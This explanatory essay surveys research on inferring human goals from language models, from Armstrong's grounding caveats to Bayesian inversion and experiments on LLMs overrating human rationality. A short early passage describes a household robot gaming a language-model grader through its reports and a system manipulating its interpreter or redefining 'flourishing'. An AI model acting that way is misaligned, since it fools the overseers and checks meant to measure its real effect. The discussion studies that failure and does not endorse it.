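Armstrong adds a "small but maybe significant caveat". A language model connects descriptions of behaviour to descriptions of goals, but both still have to connect to the world. The symbol grounding problem, which in the example of the poker player Alice concerned the symbols in her head, now concerns the machine's words. A machine might discuss "ensure human flourishing" very well, but that would be of little use to us if its words "human" and "flourishing" didn't mean what ours do.

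The descriptions of behaviour also need care, because they can depend on an assumed goal. Both chess prompts describe the queen move as suboptimal, which is true if the player is trying to win, but the move may be a good choice for a father trying to lose.

A commenter on the post saw no need for the caveat. The commenter argued that language is a model of reality. For example, "dogs are mammals" occurs more often in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. The commenter concluded that sufficiently capable models should have no trouble with symbol grounding. According to another comment, models even seemed to learn more about the world from language than from other kinds of data, since the video models of the time failed at basic physical intuitions that text-davinci-003 handled easily.

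The argument is convincing for facts about dogs, because someone who has checked will soon correct a writer who says that dogs are reptiles. Motives are different, because if writers all misread them in the same way, no observation of behaviour could correct the error.

A reply to the commenter added that even a system with an accurate model of the world will be under pressure to reinterpret the words that state its goals, because the goals are easier to meet if those words can change meaning. Human flourishing, for example, is much easier to ensure if heavily sedated people count as flourishing.

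The commenter answered that this happens only if the system pursuing the goal also controls how the words are interpreted. A separate language model could interpret them instead, and it would have no incentive to distort their meaning because it is not an agent and has no aim beyond simulating text. The response was that the first system would then have a reason to manipulate or fool the second, which is another kind of grounding failure.

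This last point seems right. A household robot might write daily reports on the family, which a language model reads to score how well the family is flourishing. The robot can raise its score by making the family better off or by learning what kind of report scores well. This makes it much like the robot in the first section that got its best reward readings in the shower. Using a separate interpreter prevents the robot from redefining "flourishing", but not from misleading the interpreter. How much this matters depends on how hard the robot tries to get a high score. Nothing was pushing GPT-3 towards a particular answer about Kasparov, so Armstrong's test provides no evidence on the question.

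### Extending "flourishing"

Armstrong's other caveat is that we have no definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future situation. A machine would need to extend these concepts much as we would, and avoid dangerous edge cases. He calls this concept extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he illustrated it with the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. When physicists abandoned the ether, some results that relied on it remained correct, but physicists had to find a new framework and extend the old results into it. Something similar can happen to a goal when the concepts used to state it break down.

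In a forum comment, Armstrong outlined how his team hoped to manage this. The machine first generates several ways of extending its reward data to new situations, including some that humanity could survive. The next step is to select among them, which requires a normative assumption about which extension is acceptable. One could ask a language model for that assumption too.

The commenter who dismissed symbol grounding also expected little trouble here, as long as the concepts are "natural abstractions", meaning roughly that many kinds of learner would arrive at them because of how the world is organised. When someone pointed out that ordinary usage leaves much about "flourishing" unspecified, the commenter agreed that it means different things to different people and suggested aiming for improvements that everyone could support. That concession weakens the case for relying on text, because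 text can't record an agreement that people haven't reached. It also fits Armstrong's view that "human preferences" is not a single natural category.

The problem grows as the future becomes less like the present. In a discussion with Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, Armstrong argued that human values look stable mainly because humans are limited. If people could modify themselves freely and become far more intelligent, little of what they value now would probably remain stable. A language model could still predict what people today would say about such a future, but their answers might be a poor guide to what the people living in it would want.

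Armstrong repeated his concern in an undated comment that appears to be later than the post. He wrote that a machine with the goal of ensuring human flourishing is of little use if it doesn't understand what "flourishing" or "human" means. He thought it could not understand either word without situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. Until it had that awareness, it would have at best "some proxy or pointer" towards the concepts.

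## Asking a model for goals or inverting its predictions of behaviour

In the comments under the 2023 post, Armstrong and SoerenMind, presumably his co-author Mindermann, discussed two ways of using what a language model has learned about people. Armstrong would describe what someone did and ask the model several ChatGPT-style questions: what the person prefers, how one could check that prediction, and what more one would need to know. SoerenMind would ask the model what a person with a given goal would do, and then work backwards from the person's actual behaviour to the goals that could have produced it. Cognitive scientists use "forward modelling" to mean predicting behaviour from goals, and "inverse modelling" to mean inferring goals from behaviour.

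The last step of SoerenMind's plan was to train a new system on the inferred reward function, so that it could outperform the people it had learned from. SoerenMind saw several problems with the plan. The language model takes the reward function as text, but training the new system requires a function that gives scores. People's true reward functions are probably too complex to resemble anything in the training text, so the model may predict badly from them. It was unclear how to invert a language model in practice. And several reward functions may explain the same behaviour.

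SoerenMind thought that more varied observations could solve this last problem. Here the language model's predictions fix the planner, so watching someone in more situations can rule out reward functions. This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, under which even a complete record of behaviour rules out no reward function, because the theorem allows any planner. But if the planner is wrong, more observations can also make an observer increasingly confident of the wrong reward function.

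### Working backwards from a bad move

Inverting a language model does not require running it in reverse. One can list some possible goals, ask the model how likely the observed action would be under each of them, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action, context) ∝ P(action | goal, context) × P(goal | context).

The sign ∝ means that one scales the results to add up to 1. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes this use of a language model's likelihoods in place of a hand-built model of how people act.

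Both factors on the right contain normative assumptions. P(goal | context) reflects an assumption about what people in that situation tend to want. P(action | goal, context) reflects an assumption about how well they pursue it, so it serves as the planner. The table applies the rule to Kasparov's bad queen move, with invented probabilities and only two possible goals, winning and losing.

| Opponent | Prior probability that he wants to win | Chance of the bad move if he wants to win | Chance of the bad move if he wants to lose | Probability that he wants to win, given the move |
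|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Deep Blue, with Kasparov's skill overestimated | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| His daughter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the weight for wanting to win is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, about 70% of the total, and the weight for wanting to lose is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. In the second row, the model underestimates how often a champion blunders, and this alone reverses the conclusion. Someone with the opposite assumptions would reach the opposite conclusion from the same move. If they were 95% sure that Kasparov wanted to lose, and thought he was so perverse that he would play badly one time in ten when trying to lose and eight times in ten when trying to win, they would end up 70% sure that he wanted to lose.

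More moves would correct the mistake in the second row. If Kasparov also played nine good moves, the observer would be almost certain that he wanted to win (treating the moves as independent), because someone trying to lose would rarely play so many. More evidence doesn't help when a person makes the same mistake most of the time. Suppose someone wants to stop after one drink but has a second on eight evenings out of ten. A model that overestimates willpower might predict a second drink on two evenings in ten if the person wants to stop, and on nine in ten if they don't. Starting from even odds, an observer using these predictions would wrongly conclude after ten evenings that the person doesn't want to stop, with odds of about 2,600 to 1.

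### Gambles, sweets and electric shocks

It therefore matters whether language models overestimate people's rationality. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested forward and inverse modelling on five models current in spring 2024: two sizes of Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o.

The forward task used choices13k, a dataset of more than 13,000 problems in which people choose between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. Liu and colleagues kept the 9,831 problems that stated the probabilities and gave people feedback. They asked the models to predict what a participant would choose, and used expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, as a standard of rationality.

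When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with expected value but only about 0.61 with people's actual choices. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with expected value. The results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked the models to predict the proportion of people choosing each gamble, or to choose as if they were participants. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

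Models that answered without reasoning treated people as less rational, but they did not predict people's choices well either. GPT-4-Turbo did best, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices and 0.41 with expected value. Liu and colleagues found that its answers were best explained by it sometimes using the stated probabilities properly and sometimes ignoring them.

GPT-4o's predictions were still better than assuming that everyone maximises expected value (0.61 against 0.48). Expected value is also a narrow standard. Someone who takes a sure $5 over an even chance of $12 may be making a mistake or may dislike risk, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. The experiment does show that the models expected people to pursue the higher average payoff more consistently than people actually do.

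The inverse task came from a 2017 psychology experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices between groups of items and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked item X. For example, choosing X over A and B together is stronger evidence than taking X when it is the only option. The items were sweets in one version and electric shocks in the other, where choosing one shock over two reveals little about which shock the person minds least. The models could not reliably rank all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had them compare every pair of choices and built a ranking from the results.

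With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Without reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51. People's rankings closely followed a model that treats the chooser as nearly rational, even though people do not choose that rationally themselves. For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's than to any rational model's, so it seems to have shared some of people's departures from those models.

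This is good evidence for Armstrong's claim that language models have absorbed the assumptions people use to interpret each other. These seem to include the mistaken assumption that other people are more rational than they really are. Asking a model directly for people's goals looks promising if the aim is to copy ordinary human judgement, but inverting the same model's forward predictions looks risky because it would often assign too low a likelihood to human mistakes, as in the second row of the table.

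But the experiment had no independent record of how much the choosers liked X, so 0.97 measures how well GPT-4o matched people's guesses, not how accurately it inferred the choosers' preferences. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the models' predictions about gambles with people's predictions. They cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves, so people may share some of the models' tendency to overestimate rationality in the forward task.

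### Later models

Newer models have not clearly lost this tendency, although most of the evidence is about what they choose themselves, which may differ from what they would predict a person would choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering default to maximising expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared people with participants simulated by GPT-4 and other models of about that age, and found the simulated participants more rational on average.

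This pattern has exceptions. In a forecasting task from that comparison, the rational response to new data was 0 in a stable environment and 0.94 in an unstable one. People's responses were 0.59 and 0.89, and GPT-4's were 0.16 and 0.33. GPT-4 was closer than people to the rational response in the stable environment and much further from it in the unstable one, but it reacted less than people did in both. This is a different fault from being too rational, and adding more human error to a model's predictions would not fix it.

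Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often when a cue presented the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, than when a cue presented it as practical. These cues shift people's choices in the same direction, which psychological theory explains by a shift of attention from price to quality. For the ten models where Sun and colleagues could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both less attention to price and more to quality. A model can thus respond to a cue as people do but for a different reason, so its predictions may fail when the prices change.

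Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. According to the abstract, as quoted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2026), GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could do this just by knowing which life most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer one life, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time, but always naming the majority's choice is right 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 may therefore know what Americans generally want without being able to tell what a particular American wants.

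### Asking about one goal at a time

So far the evidence favours asking directly. However, *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) reports an experiment on GPT-4o in which inversion did much better. A simulated diner starts where the only visible restaurant is a Chinese one, which is open. The diner walks on until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, finds it closed and goes back to eat Chinese food. A Mexican restaurant is also open. The natural explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

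Gelpí and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of 20 possible explanations for a diner's moves. When they asked it directly for the probability of each, it gave the natural explanation 1.2%, less than the 5% each would get from an even spread. Asking it to think step by step raised this to 11.9%. In the inversion method, GPT-4o estimated how likely each move would be under each explanation, and a program combined the estimates using Bayes' rule. This gave the natural explanation 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, inversion gave that explanation only 0.3%.

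In another test, a simulated office worker liked Thai and Indian food but ate something else on three occasions out of four, because of illness or what was available. Asking the model directly about the worker's tastes put 62% of the probability on plain or comfort food and about 5% on the true tastes. Inverting its predictions of behaviour put 37% on the true tastes. Inversion did better because it took into account that a sick person would probably eat plain food whatever they usually liked.

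GPT-4o had done well when Liu and colleagues asked it directly about sweets, but that task only required it to compare two simple choices at a time. The diner's route is harder to interpret because what the diner knows changes along the way. Arithmetic does not seem to have been the obstacle, since GPT-4o did about as well in a further experiment where it applied Bayes' rule itself. The gain seems to come from considering each possible goal separately. A newer model might do this unprompted, so the result is weak evidence against asking models directly in general.

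The diner was also an easy case in one respect, because it had no biases. In the further experiment, Gelpí and colleagues used as a standard an ideal observer that assumes the diner almost always takes the most efficient route. Such an assumption is usual in the field. *AutoToM* (2025) says that Bayesian inverse planning, the general method, assumes the agent acts rationally.

Inversion also can't consider goals that nobody has listed. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, built an assistant that proposes possible goals during a conversation and ranks them by pairwise comparison. They tested the ranking method separately on 30 multiple-choice questions unrelated to anyone's goals. When the right answer was guaranteed to be on the list, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking gpt-5.4-mini to pick the most likely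 answer worked 59% of the time. When a model wrote the list, both methods were right about a third of the time.

Language models may be more useful for drawing up the list than for choosing from it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes mattered and that Brown's place in the alphabet did not, but a standard statistical model of preferences treats every difference between the options as equally likely to matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, suggest reasons for choosing each option in many such pairs, condensed them into ten themes, and restricted the statistical model to those themes. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the restricted model was better at predicting choices outside its training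 data than a model restricted to random dimensions. Letting participants correct the model's inferences about them improved the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

This is close to what Armstrong proposed, and it worked on real people. The language model supplied a normative assumption about which features of a choice people care about, without having to judge any individual. But a preference model can predict someone's choices without identifying what they want, because it can also predict their mistakes. The participants' approval of the descriptions is better evidence of what they want, if we assume that people are fairly good judges of their own tastes.

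Armstrong's follow-up questions, about how to check a guess and what else to find out, also invite the model to consult the person. Early models were poor at this. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) found that models asked shoppers uninformative questions, and that choosing the questions expected to reduce uncertainty most gave better results. But people may state the wrong goal. In an example from *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a user wants to schedule a bill payment for later and use a credit card, but is mistaken about what the assistant can do and gives instructions that don't match this aim. The assistant has to ask questions to find out what the user wants.

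### Choosers with known preferences

To measure accuracy, and not just agreement, an experimenter needs choosers whose preferences are known. The usual solution is to simulate them. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, did this with GPT-5 and with Gemini and Claude models available at the time. A simulated customer divides a budget between two assets, only one of which will pay out, with equal chances. The customer's satisfaction is

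U = w × u(better outcome) + (1 − w) × u(worse outcome), where w = 1 / (2 + β).

The function u flattens as payoffs rise, by an amount that depends on how much the customer dislikes risk. The number β measures disappointment aversion, the extra weight the customer gives to the worse outcome. At β = 0 both outcomes count equally, and at β = 0.9 the worse one gets about 66% of the weight. The models saw up to 125 of the customer's past choices and recommended how to divide 25 new budgets.

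For a typical customer, with β at 0.1, GPT-5's recommendations were within about 5% of the best ones after five past choices, but 120 more did not improve them. GPT-5 learned risk aversion reasonably well, but the β implied by its advice stayed near 0 however many choices it was given. It largely failed to learn disappointment aversion across most of the range of customers. Claude learned both traits for most types of customer, and Gemini did best with strongly disappointment-averse ones. Three standard machine-learning methods also succeeded with the same data, so the choices contained enough information and GPT-5 failed to use it.

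GPT-5 seems to have kept to a textbook picture of how people choose, much as the 2024 models did with gambles. But Kim and colleagues' customers always chose what satisfied them most. Disappointment aversion counts as a preference here because the experimenters included it in the formula for satisfaction. Another economist might call it a bias and want a good adviser to ignore it.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a firm could use the same approach with real clients whose choices are systematically biased, by checking whether the recommendations match the clients' own choices. This would test whether a model can imitate a client, so a recommender that passed would repeat the client's mistakes, like the helper that copied the chess player's blunder.

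Others have added random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, unlike a bias. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested small models from 2024 on simulated travellers who repeatedly chose one of three flights. They compared each model's recommendations with those of an ideal Bayesian assistant. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B agreed with the assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. Training on the travellers' true choices raised this to 69%, and training on the assistant's recommendations, including its reasonable wrong guesses, raised it to 84%. The scores hardly changed when one of a traveller's choices was random, but fell when three were.

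*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest results on systematic error, though it did not use a language model. It trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions behind them, so that the network learned to infer reward directly from behaviour. Some of the simulated robot arms consistently reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The network still inferred the right goals, because the error was consistent and the training examples revealed what it was. In a separate grid-world test with several kinds of biased agent, the direct method equalled or beat one that first learned a model of how the agents plan and then inverted that model.

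An arm that always reaches for the mirror image of its goal is much like the reversed Kasparov. The network could infer the arm's goal only because the experimenters had labelled the training examples with the true goals, and those labels served as normative assumptions. The method also requires new behaviour to come from the same kinds of agent as the training examples.

Nobody has such labels for humans. The nearest substitute is what people write about each other's motives, which Armstrong wants to use and SoerenMind distrusts. To test how good a substitute this is, researchers could show a current language model the choices of a simulated person with a known bias and known wants, then compare asking the model for the person's goals with inverting its predictions of the person's behaviour. Kim and colleagues propose a similar test as future work, using present bias, the tendency to give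 too much weight to immediate rewards. Even then, the experimenters would have to decide whether the simulated person's impatience was a mistake or part of what the person wanted.
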